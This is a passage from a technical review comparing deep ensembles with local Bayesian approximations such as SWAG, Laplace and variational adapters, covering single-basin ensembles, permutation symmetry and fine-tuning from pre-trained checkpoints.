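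SWAG and Laplace start from finished networks, so the effect of the local posterior can be separated from that of training. Jordahn and colleagues also tried two methods that affect training itself: Monte Carlo dropout and IVON, a recent optimiser for variational inference. With the smaller ResNet, both beat plain networks in small ensembles and fell behind in large ones. With the larger ResNet, dropout followed much the same pattern, but IVON did worse than plain networks at every ensemble size. Dropout still beat plain networks at 20 members on the film reviews (an NLL of 0.381 against 0.388) and on the molecules, perhaps because it reduced overfitting. IVON did poorly on the film reviews and failed to learn the molecule task. Limited tuning may explain its weak results.

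Sheinkman and Wade (2025), in *The Architecture and Evaluation of Bayesian Neural Networks*, report a more favourable result for variational ensembles. Combining several variational approximations gave about the same accuracy as Markov chain Monte Carlo with much less computation. They worked with small networks, for example fitting a noisy one-dimensional curve from 500 points. The comparison with Markov chain Monte Carlo does not show whether the local distributions improve on a plain ensemble. Local approximation also failed badly in networks with 1,000 or more hidden units and a sigmoid activation function, where mean-field variational inference returned predictions from the prior, unaffected by the data.

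### What local sampling costs

The plain ensemble of 20 networks needed 20 forward passes per prediction, while the SWAG ensemble needed 200, because SWAG changes the weights in every layer and each sample therefore requires a full pass. On four of the five combinations of model and dataset, two plain networks had a better log-likelihood than one SWAG model with 200 samples. The exception was the larger ResNet on CIFAR-10, where the SWAG model had an NLL of 0.146, compared with 0.161 for two plain networks and 0.134 for five.

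Last-layer methods avoid most of these passes because each member reruns only its final layer for each sample. With 256 features and ten classes, that layer has 2,560 weights, so 200 samples take about half a million multiplications, a small fraction of the work in the convolutional layers. A last-layer Laplace ensemble of 20 takes only slightly more computation than a plain one, so a smaller budget does not explain its lower rank among the large ensembles.

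The formula that Eschenhagen and colleagues used avoids even the repeated sampling, but it needs a prior variance tuned for it. Jordahn and colleagues found that 20 networks on CIFAR-10 had an NLL of 0.146 with sampling and 0.147 with the formula when they tuned the variance separately for each method. When they tuned it for sampling and then used the formula, the NLL rose to 0.307.

Memory can be a problem for both kinds of method. SWAG stores r + 2 numbers for every weight. Most of these experiments used r = 100, so each member takes as much memory as 102 networks, and 20 members take as much as 2,040. Drawing the 200 samples in advance and discarding the Gaussians would reduce this to 200 networks, still ten times the plain ensemble. For the Laplace approximation, a full covariance matrix over 2,560 weights (256 features and 10 classes) has about 6.6 million entries, and with 100 classes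 it has about 655 million. Eschenhagen and colleagues instead store two small matrices, one for the classes and one for the features, which have about 75,500 entries in total with 100 classes.

SWAG also requires extra training. Jordahn and colleagues trained a smaller ResNet for 100 epochs, then ran SWAG for another 100 at each of 21 learning rates to find the best one. The 2,100 extra epochs per network would have been enough to train 21 more networks. Jordahn and colleagues recommend adding more plain networks unless memory limits the number, in which case they recommend last-layer Laplace approximations.

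## Building an ensemble inside one basin

Fitting a Gaussian around a trained network is one way to draw an ensemble from a single basin, but better members may lie elsewhere in the basin. In *How Good is a Single Basin?*, Lion, Noci and colleagues (2024) looked for them by training every member fully while keeping all of them in one basin. They compared several such ensembles with an ordinary deep ensemble. Every ensemble had five members and so needed five forward passes per prediction.

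### Testing whether networks share a basin

The test for two networks comes from Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. They measured the error E along the straight line between the two weight settings and computed the height of the barrier:

barrier = max over α of E(αw₁ + (1 − α)w₂) − ½[E(w₁) + E(w₂)], for α from 0 to 1

Two networks are linearly connected if the barrier between them is about zero. Frankle and colleagues allowed up to two percentage points for noise.

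With five networks, checking pairs is not enough. Three networks can have low loss along every edge of the triangle between them and high loss in the middle. Lion and colleagues therefore mixed all the members at once, with random weights λᵢ that are positive and sum to one, and computed

q(λ) = Acc(Σ λᵢwᵢ) − Σ λᵢ Acc(wᵢ)

The quantity q is the accuracy of the mixed network minus the average accuracy of its members. The reported value is an average over 50 random mixtures. A value near zero or above means that the members share a basin, although an average could hide a few bad mixtures. For a deep ensemble on CIFAR-100, the value was −68.2 points. The members had an average accuracy of 73.4%, so the mixed networks were right about 5% of the time.

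### Separate basins as copies of one another

Some barriers may exist only because two networks store the same features in different orders. For example, a network with one input and two hidden units can compute ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), where ReLU(z) is z for positive z and 0 otherwise. Its output is x for every input. The first unit has incoming and outgoing weights of 1, and the second has incoming and outgoing weights of −1. Swapping the units changes the weights but not the output. Averaging the original and swapped weights makes every weight zero, so the network midway between the two outputs 0 for every input.

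In general, if P is a matrix that reorders the units of a layer, the changes

W′ = PW, b′ = Pb, and W′ = WPᵀ in the next layer

leave the function as it was. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, count about 10⁵⁵¹⁰⁹ such reorderings for a ResNet50. The copies also appear in the posterior. *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2023) estimates the posterior of a network with two hidden units from 10,000 checkpoints, and its main mode appears twice.

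In 2021 Entezari and colleagues proposed a much stronger idea, the permutation hypothesis. It holds that if networks are wide enough, most solutions found by gradient descent can have their hidden units reordered so that no loss barrier remains between any two of them. Most of the basins that training reaches would then be copies of one basin.

If this hypothesis is true, it would challenge the usual explanation of why deep ensembles beat local methods. Reordering a network's units does not change its predictions, so networks found in five different basins could be reordered to lie in one basin and would still disagree as much as before. An ensemble would then not need to visit several basins to get that disagreement.

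Ainsworth and colleagues tested the hypothesis by searching for the reordering that brings one network's weights as close as possible to another's. Finding the best reordering is intractable for deep networks, so their fastest method improves one layer at a time, holding the others fixed, until no layer changes, which usually takes seconds to minutes. On CIFAR-10, the barrier between two ResNets fell to zero when the networks were very wide, but not at the usual width. On ImageNet, it fell by 67%. A failed search does not refute the hypothesis, because the search cannot check every reordering and may miss one that works.

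Theory for simpler networks also suggests that width lowers the barrier. In *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity*, Zhan et al. (2025) show that in sufficiently wide two-layer networks, the barrier after reordering shrinks to zero at a rate of 1/√m, where m is the width.

### Why reordering five members failed

If the search worked for a whole deep ensemble, it would produce a single-basin ensemble with exactly the same accuracy. Lion and colleagues tried this with ResNet20, reordering four members to match the first. The average q on CIFAR-100 rose only from −68.2 to −44.9. They then matched each member to all the others, which raised the average to −41.0. On CIFAR-10 the two methods reached −25.8 and −14.6, still far from zero.

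The obvious weakness of the first method is that two members can each match the first member well without matching each other. Limited width is probably another cause. Lion and colleagues used a ResNet20 with four times the usual number of channels, but Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025) note in *Do We Really Need Permutations?* that earlier searches needed 32 times the usual width to remove the barrier for this architecture.

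The later paper *Linear Mode Connectivity between Multiple Models modulo Permutation Symmetries* (Ito, Yamada and Kumagai, 2025) confirmed that methods designed for two networks can fail to bring several into one basin. Its method, which searches for all the reorderings together, did better. Averaging the weights of the reordered networks gave a network with nearly the same test loss as the originals, and the barriers between all pairs were small. The failure that Lion and colleagues report therefore seems to come from the search method and the network size, and does not show that the members' basins were truly different.

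There is also evidence that a reordering can align whole basins, not just two networks. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) reports that a reordering that connects two finished networks also connects other networks branched from the same two runs, if they branched after about five epochs.

### Two ensembles built without other basins

Lion and colleagues also trained single-basin ensembles directly, in two ways. The first saves checkpoints from a long run. On CIFAR-100, they lowered the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 over 190 epochs, then held it constant and saved the weights every 190 epochs until they had five networks. Unlike in a snapshot ensemble, the learning rate never rises, so the weights stay in the basin.

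The other way uses a finding by Frankle and colleagues about when a network settles into a basin during training. They trained a network for k steps, made two copies, and finished training each copy with a different data order and different random augmentation. When the split came at initialisation, the error along the straight line between the copies' weights rose to the level of random guessing for every network except a small one for handwritten digits. This rise disappeared when the split came later, after 3% of training for ResNet20 on CIFAR-10 and after 20% for ResNet50 on ImageNet. Giving every copy a full-length training run after the split made no difference in a test with ResNet20 and VGG-16, so the shorter time that later copies had to drift apart does not explain the result.

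Lion and colleagues therefore trained one network past this point and branched five runs from it. On CIFAR-100, the runs shared the first 40 epochs, then each trained separately for 150 more. The shared part needs to run only once, so the ensemble could take 790 epochs in total, compared with 950 for five independent runs. When the runs branched earlier, the members disagreed more but were less well connected.

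Both ensembles stayed in one basin. On CIFAR-100 the average q was 0.9 for the branched runs and 3.3 for the checkpoints, so mixing the weights improved on the individual networks. Both ensembles nearly matched the deep ensemble on CIFAR-10, where averaging adds little accuracy, but fell clearly short of it on harder tasks.

### Copying the other members into the basin

Next, Lion and colleagues used distillation to test whether a better ensemble existed in the basin at all. They first trained an ordinary deep ensemble with weights w₁ to w₅. They then returned to the early branching point of the first run and trained new networks from there, each one imitating a different member wⱼ. The loss for such a network is

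L(w) = Σₙ [(1 − β) τ² KL(p(xₙ; wⱼ, τ) ‖ p(xₙ; w, τ)) − β log p(yₙ | xₙ; w)]

where p(x; w, τ) is the softmax of the logits divided by a temperature τ. The first term pulls the new network's probabilities towards those of wⱼ, and the second is the ordinary loss on the true labels. With β = 1 the first term vanishes, which leaves the plain branched ensemble. Lion and colleagues used β = 0.2 and τ = 3.

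Raising the temperature τ increases the teacher's smaller probabilities, so the student learns more about how the teacher ranks the wrong classes. Logits of 6, 3 and 0, for example, give probabilities of 0.95, 0.05 and 0.002 at τ = 1, but 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at τ = 3. The factor τ² compensates for the smaller gradients that softer probabilities produce.

Starting the students after the branching point was enough to keep them in one basin, with an average q of 0.4 on CIFAR-100, even though nothing in this loss keeps them close to one another.

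The table shows ensemble accuracy. Tiny ImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet. The vision transformers, which split an image into patches and process them with attention layers, were not pre-trained.

| | Deep ensemble | Checkpoints | Branched runs | Distilled, one basin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 94.43% | 94.00% | 94.17% | 94.46% |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-100 | 78.15% | 74.95% | 75.92% | 77.56% |
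| ResNet20, Tiny ImageNet | 62.85% | 58.36% | 59.83% | 62.61% |
| Transformer, CIFAR-10 | 85.10% | – | 84.28% | 84.55% |
| Transformer, CIFAR-100 | 59.88% | – | 57.81% | 58.70% |
| Transformer, Tiny ImageNet | 44.05% | – | 39.50% | 42.31% |

For ResNet20, distillation closed 74% of the gap between the branched and deep ensembles on CIFAR-100 and 92% on Tiny ImageNet. For the transformers, it closed only 43% and 62%, respectively. The distilled ResNets were also about as robust as the deep ensemble on a selection of corrupted CIFAR-100 images.

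Lion and colleagues conclude that a single basin contains enough variety for an ensemble built inside it to come close to a deep ensemble, at least for convolutional networks. They see no conflict with the results of Fort and colleagues, who sampled around finished solutions, because their own runs separated much earlier in training.

### Stronger members or more varied ones

An ensemble can improve because its members disagree more or because each one is better. The averages for ResNet20 on CIFAR-100 help to separate these two causes. The last row is a control, for which Lion and colleagues trained a deep ensemble from separate initialisations with the same distillation loss.

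| | Average member | Ensemble | Gain from averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 73.44% | 78.15% | 4.71 points |
| Branched runs | 73.53% | 75.92% | 2.39 points |
| Distilled, one basin | 75.33% | 77.56% | 2.23 points |
| Deep ensemble with distillation | 75.20% | 78.42% | 3.22 points |

Distillation raised the accuracy of the single-basin ensemble by 1.64 points and that of its average member by 1.80, so the gain from averaging shrank slightly. For both architectures on all three datasets, the distilled ensemble gained less over its average member than the branched ensemble did.

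More accurate members make fewer errors for averaging to correct, so a smaller gain does not necessarily mean the members are less varied. Dividing each gain by the average member's error rate adjusts for this. Averaging removed 9.0% of the average member's errors in both the branched and the distilled ensembles, and 17.7% in the deep ensemble. By this measure, distillation made the members more accurate but not more varied.

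Distillation is known to improve individual networks even when the teacher is no better than the student. Lion and colleagues reasoned that if this effect explained their result, distillation should improve deep ensembles by a similar amount. But the deep ensemble improved by only 0.27 points on CIFAR-100 and 0.44 on Tiny ImageNet, and on CIFAR-10 the transformers became slightly worse. Lion and colleagues therefore attribute most of the single-basin ensemble's improvement to knowledge from the other basins.

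The control rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that distillation improves every ensemble equally. Distillation improved the individual members of the deep ensemble by 1.76 points on CIFAR-100, almost exactly as much as those in the single basin. But the deep ensemble as a whole hardly improved, because averaging now removed only 13.0% of its members' errors, down from 17.7%. In the single basin, averaging removed 9.0% both before and after distillation.

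That difference has at least two possible explanations. Imitating five different teachers may have preserved variety that distillation would otherwise have removed, which would support Lion and colleagues' reading. Or the branched runs may already have had so little variety that distillation could not remove much more. Distilling the branches from teachers inside the same basin would help distinguish these explanations. If that ensemble also reached about 77.5%, teachers from other basins would not have been necessary for the result.

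The control also allows a cleaner comparison between one basin and several, because the members of both distilled ensembles are equally accurate. On CIFAR-100, the ensemble from several basins was more accurate by 0.86 points with ResNet20 and 1.22 with transformers. On Tiny ImageNet, it was more accurate by 0.68 and 1.98 points. Staying in one basin therefore still reduced accuracy, but by much less than the 2.23-point gap between the plain branched and deep ensembles. The effect on the quality of the probabilities might be different, since these figures only measure accuracy.

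### Good ensembles exist in one basin but are hard to find

The distilled ensemble shows that a single basin can contain five networks that together nearly match a deep ensemble. Finding them this way doesn't take less training compute, because the method starts by training the deep ensemble. Lion and colleagues acknowledge this and present distillation as a way to study the loss surface. Their best ensemble built without the other basins was 2.2 points behind the deep ensemble on CIFAR-100 and 3.0 behind on Tiny ImageNet with ResNet20.

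Very wide networks may not need any special method. In *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, Ito and colleagues averaged the weights of independently trained networks without reordering their units. For ResNet20 at 32 times its usual width, the averaged network was only 2.7 points less accurate on CIFAR-10 than the two originals. Reordering the units before averaging increased the gap to 5.1 points.

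They explain this by showing that, in a wide network, the features of two independent runs barely interfere with each other. The output of layer ℓ in the mixed network is then approximately

f_ℓ(λw₁ + (1 − λ)w₂) ≈ λ^ℓ f_ℓ(w₁) + (1 − λ)^ℓ f_ℓ(w₂)

With three layers and λ = ½, the mixed network's logits are one eighth of f(w₁) + f(w₂), or a quarter of the two networks' average logits. It therefore ranks the classes as an ensemble of the two would, but with much less confidence, which temperature scaling can correct. At this width, ordinary training runs end in nearly the same basin, so whether a barrier separates two networks depends partly on their size.

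This saves no computation at test time. A network 32 times as wide has about a thousand times as many weights, and each pass needs about a thousand times as many operations, far more than two networks of normal width would need.

Another follow-up suggests that a second training run contains useful information even when it is used only to shift the first network's weights slightly. In *BUMP*, Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) reordered the units of a second ResNet20 to match the first, then moved the first network's weights a tenth of the way towards the second's. At 16 times the usual width, this raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 by an average of 0.18 points. Moving the same distance in a random direction had no effect, and moving towards the second network without reordering it lowered accuracy slightly. Mixing the weights this way and also averaging the logits gave higher accuracy than averaging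 the logits alone. Like distillation, however, the technique needs a second independent run.

Finding varied members without other runs requires knowing which directions inside a basin are safe to move in. Lanzillotta and Hofmann (2026), in *Flat oceans*, show how to compute some of them. (Hofmann also co-authored the single-basin study.) For a given network and dataset, they construct large convex regions of weight space where the network's outputs on that dataset stay exactly or nearly constant. In one small network, they could typically move about 300 times as far along these directions as along ordinary ones before the outputs changed noticeably.

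The outputs are constant only on the chosen data, so they may change on new inputs, as they did for w₂ in the two-feature classifier. These regions could therefore supply ensemble members, and Lanzillotta and Hofmann suggest using them to explore the posterior. However, weights that the training data do not constrain may add little except noise.

Independent runs are still the more reliable choice. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* reports that, within the range of table sizes used in pretraining, deep ensembles improved on the log-likelihood of their average member by 1.7% to 3.1%. Sampling around one solution with the variational optimiser IVON improved on the centre of its distribution by 0.2% to 2.5%. The improvement from sampling was smaller for larger models and levelled off by about eight samples.

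## Ensembles fine-tuned from one pre-trained network

In most of the ensembles described so far, each member started from its own random weights. Developers of large models now usually start from a network already trained on a large general dataset (a pre-trained checkpoint) and train it a little further on their own task, which is called fine-tuning. Several fine-tuning runs from one checkpoint need little computation, but because they all start from the same weights, they may not reach different modes.

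### Why fine-tuned copies stay close together

Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, compared networks fine-tuned from ImageNet weights with networks trained from random weights. The tasks were to classify chest X-rays, photographs, clip art and quick sketches. They found no barrier on the straight line between two fine-tuned networks, but a clear one between two networks trained from scratch, even when both runs started from the same random weights.

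This fits the finding by Frankle and colleagues that two training runs end in the same basin if they separate late enough. Runs fine-tuned from a shared checkpoint separate very late, because they have all of pre-training in common.

The fine-tuned networks were also similar in other ways. On clip art, the distance between the weights of two fine-tuned networks was 178, compared with 822 for two networks trained from scratch. On X-rays the distances were closer, at 200 and 255, but the fine-tuned networks still had much more similar internal features. On a scale where 1 means identical, the features of two fine-tuned networks scored 0.82 in an early block of layers and 0.16 in the last one, compared with 0.01 and 0.04 for two networks trained from scratch. Two fine-tuned networks also made more of the same mistakes.

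Averaging cannot remove errors that the networks share, so an ensemble fine-tuned from one checkpoint should gain less from averaging than an ensemble of independent networks. Its lead over a distribution fitted around one fine-tuned network should also be smaller.

### Large gains for image networks, almost none for text

Seligmann and colleagues tested many Bayesian methods in this setting. They used WILDS, a collection of datasets whose test data differ from the training data in realistic ways. Five of their six WILDS tasks involved fine-tuning:

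- *iWildCam*: identify 182 animal species in photographs from new camera locations (ResNet-50).
- *FMoW*: classify buildings and land use in satellite images from later years (DenseNet-121).
- *RxRx1*: identify which of 1,139 genetic treatments a cell received, in new experimental batches (ResNet-50).
- *CivilComments*: detect toxic comments, scored on the demographic group where the model does worst (DistilBERT, a small language transformer).
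- *Amazon*: predict star ratings from the text of reviews by new reviewers (DistilBERT).

Ordinary calibration error does not show whether a model is too confident or not confident enough. Seligmann and colleagues therefore also used a signed version, which drops the absolute value:

sECE = Σ (|B|/n) · [accuracy(B) − confidence(B)]

The sum is the overall accuracy minus the average confidence, so a negative value means overconfidence. Errors in opposite directions can cancel. If half the answers have 90% confidence and are right 80% of the time, and the other half have 60% confidence and are right 70% of the time, the signed error is zero and the ordinary error is 0.10. In practice, nearly all of a model's predictions erred in the same direction, so the two measures were usually about the same size.

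The next table gives results for the shifted images. The ensembles had five members, all fine-tuned from one checkpoint with a new random last layer for each. The sampling methods averaged ten samples.

| | Single network | SWAG | Deep ensemble | Ensemble of SWAG models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam, accuracy | 70.8% | 73.3% | 75.2% | 76.2% |
| iWildCam, signed error | −0.140 | −0.117 | −0.015 | −0.033 |
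| FMoW, accuracy | 51.8% | 52.0% | 56.9% | 57.0% |
| FMoW, signed error | −0.353 | −0.327 | −0.128 | −0.124 |
| RxRx1, accuracy | 8.3% | 8.6% | 12.2% | 12.6% |
| RxRx1, signed error | −0.262 | −0.301 | −0.061 | −0.078 |

The ensembles clearly outperformed SWAG with half as many forward passes, even though their members all started from the same checkpoint. Adding SWAG to each member improved the results only slightly further. On the sixth task, predicting wealth from satellite images, the networks were trained from scratch. Ensembles also scored slightly higher there, but the differences were within the margin of error.

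Text gave a very different result. The CivilComments columns are for the worst group.

| | CivilComments: accuracy | Signed error | NLL | Amazon: accuracy | Signed error | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 42.0% | −0.353 | 1.455 | 65.5% | −0.067 | 0.815 |
| Deep ensemble | 41.9% | −0.349 | 1.416 | 65.9% | −0.058 | 0.800 |
| SWAG | 44.8% | −0.184 | 0.872 | 63.9% | +0.031 | 0.840 |
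| Ensemble of SWAG models | 42.9% | −0.183 | 0.819 | 64.6% | +0.040 | 0.828 |
| Last-layer variational inference | 53.7% | −0.361 | 2.192 | 69.5% | −0.154 | 0.898 |
| Ensemble of the same | 52.5% | −0.338 | 1.801 | 70.9% | −0.105 | 0.748 |

The deep ensemble fine-tuned from one pre-trained network was hardly better than a single network. Variational inference on the classification head alone raised accuracy by 12 points on CivilComments and 4 on Amazon. It also adds little computation per prediction because it applies only to the last layer.

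That gain does not seem to come from better uncertainty. The variational models were more overconfident than the plain ones on both tasks and had a higher NLL. On Amazon, their accuracy rose just as much on reviews from familiar reviewers, from 67.8% to 73.0%. Seligmann and colleagues tried weaker regularisation for the plain network on CivilComments and last-layer versions of dropout and SWAG on Amazon, but neither accounted for the difference.

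SWAG's better calibration on CivilComments is also less useful than it looks. Predicting 50% for both classes would give an NLL of 0.693, lower than any method achieved on the worst group. SWAG came closest because it was less confident everywhere. Over all comments it was badly underconfident, and its NLL was 0.396, compared with 0.207 for the plain network.

Seligmann and colleagues suspect that the text ensembles failed because all members started at the same weights and converged to the same mode. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the image networks shared a checkpoint too. The number of training steps was also similar, at 97,000 on iWildCam and 84,000 on CivilComments, but the learning rate was three to ten times lower for text, which may have kept the members closer together. On text, the plain models were also well calibrated on average, with a signed error of only −0.012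 over all comments, so averaging had less overconfidence to remove. Even so, the ensemble of variational models had the lowest NLL in the table on Amazon. Both text tasks used DistilBERT, so the result may not apply to other language models.

### One pre-trained start against five

To measure how much worse an ensemble performs when its members share a checkpoint, researchers need several independently pre-trained networks. Sadrtdinov, Pozdeev and colleagues (2023), in *To Stay or Not to Stay in the Pre-train Basin*, used five ResNet-50s pre-trained on ImageNet with labels and five pre-trained without labels. They compared ensembles of five networks fine-tuned from one checkpoint with ensembles whose members each started from a different checkpoint. One of their datasets was SUN-397, which contains scenes in 397 categories.

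| Pre-training and task | One start | One start, snapshots | One start, star | Five starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled, CIFAR-10 | 97.52% | 97.30% | 97.39% | 97.69% |
| Labelled, CIFAR-100 | 85.65% | 86.04% | 86.30% | 86.82% |
| Labelled, SUN-397 | 62.23% | 63.63% | 64.20% | 64.65% |
| Unlabelled, CIFAR-10 | 97.97% | 97.94% | 98.06% | 98.14% |
| Unlabelled, CIFAR-100 | 87.33% | 87.11% | 87.63% | 88.10% |
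| Unlabelled, SUN-397 | 65.77% | 65.79% | 66.37% | 67.04% |

Ensembles fine-tuned from five pre-trained networks always did best, beating ordinary fine-tuning from one pre-trained network by 0.2 to 2.4 points. All the ensembles need five forward passes per prediction, so the extra compute is entirely in pre-training.

The middle columns show attempts to get more variety from a single checkpoint. Sadrtdinov and colleagues first used snapshot ensembles, varying the maximum learning rate and cycle length. Low rates produced networks that were too similar, while high rates and long cycles produced networks that left the basin, with a region of low accuracy between the first and the fifth. These networks stayed accurate on the training images, but each did worse on test images than the one before. The best settings kept all five networks inside the basin.

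This reverses the pattern for networks trained from scratch, where snapshot ensembles did well by moving between modes. A fine-tuned network starts with features learned from a much larger dataset, and these degrade as it moves further from the checkpoint to fit the small target dataset. Seligmann and colleagues suspect a similar problem with an ensemble that pushes its members apart in weight space. That ensemble was 72.3% accurate on iWildCam, compared with 75.2% for the plain ensemble.

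The ensembles with five starts did best, so using different basins is not harmful in itself. Each of their members stayed near its own good pre-trained solution. The attempt to reach another basin using only the target data failed.

The "star" method avoids some of the damage. It fine-tunes one network normally, then trains every other member separately from that network for one more learning-rate cycle. Each of these members is only one cycle away from the first network, so later members are no worse than earlier ones. The star method closed 81% of the gap between ensembles fine-tuned from one pre-trained network and those fine-tuned from five on SUN-397 with labelled pre-training, and 39% on CIFAR-100 with unlabelled pre-training. On CIFAR-10 with labelled pre-training, it did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning.

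Because the star's members share a basin, their weights can also be averaged into one network (a "model soup"), which needs only one forward pass. On CIFAR-100, the soup was as accurate as the five-member star ensemble. On corrupted images, it was better than both the star ensemble and the ordinary ensemble from one checkpoint. The star ensemble compared less well with the ordinary one on those images than on clean ones, which suggests that variety among members matters more under distribution shift.

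Sadrtdinov and colleagues repeated the test on ImageNet with CLIP, a larger model pre-trained on images and their captions. The star again beat ordinary fine-tuning from one checkpoint. They did not compare it with fine-tuning from several separately pre-trained checkpoints because pre-training CLIP repeatedly would have taken too much computation, as it would for most large language models.

### Ensembles of adapters

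Storing several complete language models is often impossible too. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces the storage by freezing the pre-trained weight matrix W₀ and training only a small correction:

W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 8, B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, so together they contain 65,536 weights, or 0.4% of the number in W₀. Ten such corrections, called adapters, add about 4% to the layer's weights, but each adapter still requires its own forward pass. *LoRA ensembles for large language model fine-tuning* (Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph, 2023) proposed ensembles of this kind and found that they consistently improved accuracy and uncertainty estimates.

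In *LoRA-Ensemble*, Mühlematter, Halbheer and colleagues (2024) trained ensembles of 16 vision transformers from one checkpoint, either fine-tuning all the weights or training only adapters. The networks with adapters differed more from one another than the fully fine-tuned networks did, even though they shared nearly all their weights.

| | CIFAR-100: accuracy | NLL | Skin lesions: accuracy | NLL |
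|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network, all weights | 76.6% | 1.181 | 84.1% | 1.138 |
| One adapter | 79.6% | 0.671 | 83.2% | 0.569 |
| 16 networks, all weights | 79.8% | 0.745 | 85.8% | 0.536 |
| 16 adapters | 82.5% | 0.587 | 88.0% | 0.342 |

On the skin images, the adapters disagreed much more than the fully fine-tuned networks did. Averaging removed 29% of the average adapter's errors, compared with 11% for full fine-tuning. Mühlematter and colleagues traced the greater disagreement to the weights. Full fine-tuning kept the main directions of the pre-trained matrices, while each adapter added strong new directions that were nearly perpendicular to those of the other adapters. This does not show whether the adapters lie in different basins, because the loss between them would have to be measured.

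On CIFAR-100, by contrast, the adapter ensemble was better mainly because each adapter was better, since averaging removed about 14% of the errors in both cases. The advantage disappeared on text, where full fine-tuning was slightly more accurate at classifying film reviews.

### Bayesian adapters

Adapters are also small enough for more careful posterior approximations. Instead of training ten of them, one can train one and fit a distribution around it. Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, compared several ways of doing this:

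- *Laplace* applies the Laplace approximation to a finished adapter.
- *BLoB* applies mean-field variational inference to the matrix A.
- *ScalaBL* places a short random vector s between the two matrices, W = W₀ + B diag(s) A, so a rank-8 adapter needs only eight standard deviations per layer.
- *TFB* adds noise to a finished adapter and increases it until the fit to the training data starts to suffer.

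The table shows results for two small Qwen3 language models on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions with four possible answers.

| | Forward passes | 0.6 billion weights: accuracy | Calibration error | NLL | 1.7 billion weights: accuracy | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One adapter | 1 | 60.1% | 0.363 | 3.964 | 78.0% | 1.973 |
| One adapter, temperature-scaled | 1 | 60.1% | 0.084 | 1.060 | 78.0% | 0.658 |
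| Ten independent adapters | 10 | 62.3% | 0.245 | 2.526 | 78.9% | 1.423 |
| Laplace | 1, plus gradients | 58.3% | 0.057 | 1.034 | 77.1% | 0.737 |
| TFB | 10 | 60.4% | 0.224 | 2.031 | 77.9% | 1.232 |
| ScalaBL | 10 | 62.8% | 0.122 | 1.015 | 78.8% | 0.603 |
| BLoB | 10 | 63.3% | 0.045 | 0.902 | 79.1% | 0.634 |

With the same ten passes, the variational adapters were as accurate as the ensemble and gave far better probabilities. Even one adapter with a tuned temperature had less than half the ensemble's NLL. The ensemble of ten adapters had a higher NLL than the 1.386 obtained by assigning equal probability to all four answers.

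The reason is probably that all ten adapters became extremely overconfident, and averaging corrected only part of this. Training ran for 5,000 steps of four questions each, or about 18 passes through a training set of only 1,119 questions. Samplawski and colleagues tuned a temperature for the single adapter but not for the ensemble, which makes the comparison unfair to the ensemble by Ashukha and colleagues' standard. The accuracies suggest that the real gap is small. On OpenBookQA, another set of science questions, the ensemble had the highest accuracy of any method with the smaller model (71.2%, against 70.2% for BLoB).

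When Samplawski and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight model on between 160 and about 10,000 sentence-completion problems, the Bayesian methods gave better probabilities when trained on the small sets, but the differences between methods disappeared as the sets grew.

Disagreement between samples was more useful for choosing which examples to label next. In each round of this test, the method selected ten unlabelled examples for labelling, and the model was trained again. Sampling methods selected the examples on which their samples disagreed most, and single-prediction methods selected those with the least certain predictions. ScalaBL did best, and independent adapters and TFB also did well. Laplace did poorly, perhaps because so few examples gave a bad estimate of the curvature.

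*Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tried a more flexible distribution. It generates both adapter matrices from smaller random matrices and uses a normalizing flow to reshape the distribution of the smaller ones. With Llama-2-7B on OpenBookQA, four samples gave an accuracy of 81.6% and an NLL of 0.49. Ten BLoB samples gave 81.5% and 0.50, Laplace 78.1% and 0.62, and one temperature-scaled adapter 77.7% and 0.67. On a small set of two-choice problems, the method had the best accuracy and calibration error but a worse NLL than temperature scaling (0.79 against 0.68).

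Lin and colleagues also measured costs relative to one ordinary adapter:

| | Samples | Training time | Prediction time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent adapters | 3 | 3× | 3× |
| Laplace | – | 1.1× | 4.4× |
| BLoB | 4 | 1.1× | 6.3× |
| Bayesian-LoRA | 2 | 1.2× | 1.5× |
| Bayesian-LoRA | 4 | 1.2× | 2.8× |

Three independent adapters take about as long per prediction as four Bayesian-LoRA samples, and half as long as four BLoB samples. But Lin and colleagues report no accuracy or NLL for independent adapters. The only ensemble they score consists of checkpoints from one run, so their results don't show which method is better on an equal budget.

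Mühlematter and colleagues compared an adapter ensemble with Laplace on film reviews. The ensemble was more accurate, had a lower NLL and made predictions more than ten times faster. Laplace had a slightly lower calibration error.

### Sampling part of Llama 3

According to *Position* (Sommer and Rügamer, 2026), Duffield and colleagues (2025) sampled a larger share of a language model's weights, 218 million of Llama 3's 8 billion, using a stochastic-gradient version of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a Markov chain method. The score for detecting out-of-distribution text rose from 0.80 to 0.95, but the loss on English text worsened from 4.20 to 4.40. If that loss is the usual average per token, the model's typical probability for the correct token fell by about 18%.

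The baseline was a single model trained with ordinary gradient descent, not an ensemble. Sommer and Rügamer cite the experiment as evidence that sampling can compete with strong alternatives. It does show that sampling under 3% of the weights can greatly improve detection, though with a higher prediction loss. But several independently fine-tuned models might also have improved detection, perhaps without raising the loss.

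### How much of the advantage depends on pre-training

The main evidence that the advantage of several modes depends on separate pre-training comes from the ResNet-50 experiments by Sadrtdinov and colleagues. Separate checkpoints helped on every task, but on some tasks the star method recovered much of the difference without any new pre-training. The large gains on WILDS images also show that one checkpoint can be enough for a useful ensemble. For image networks, fine-tuning from one checkpoint therefore reduces the advantage of several modes but does not eliminate it.

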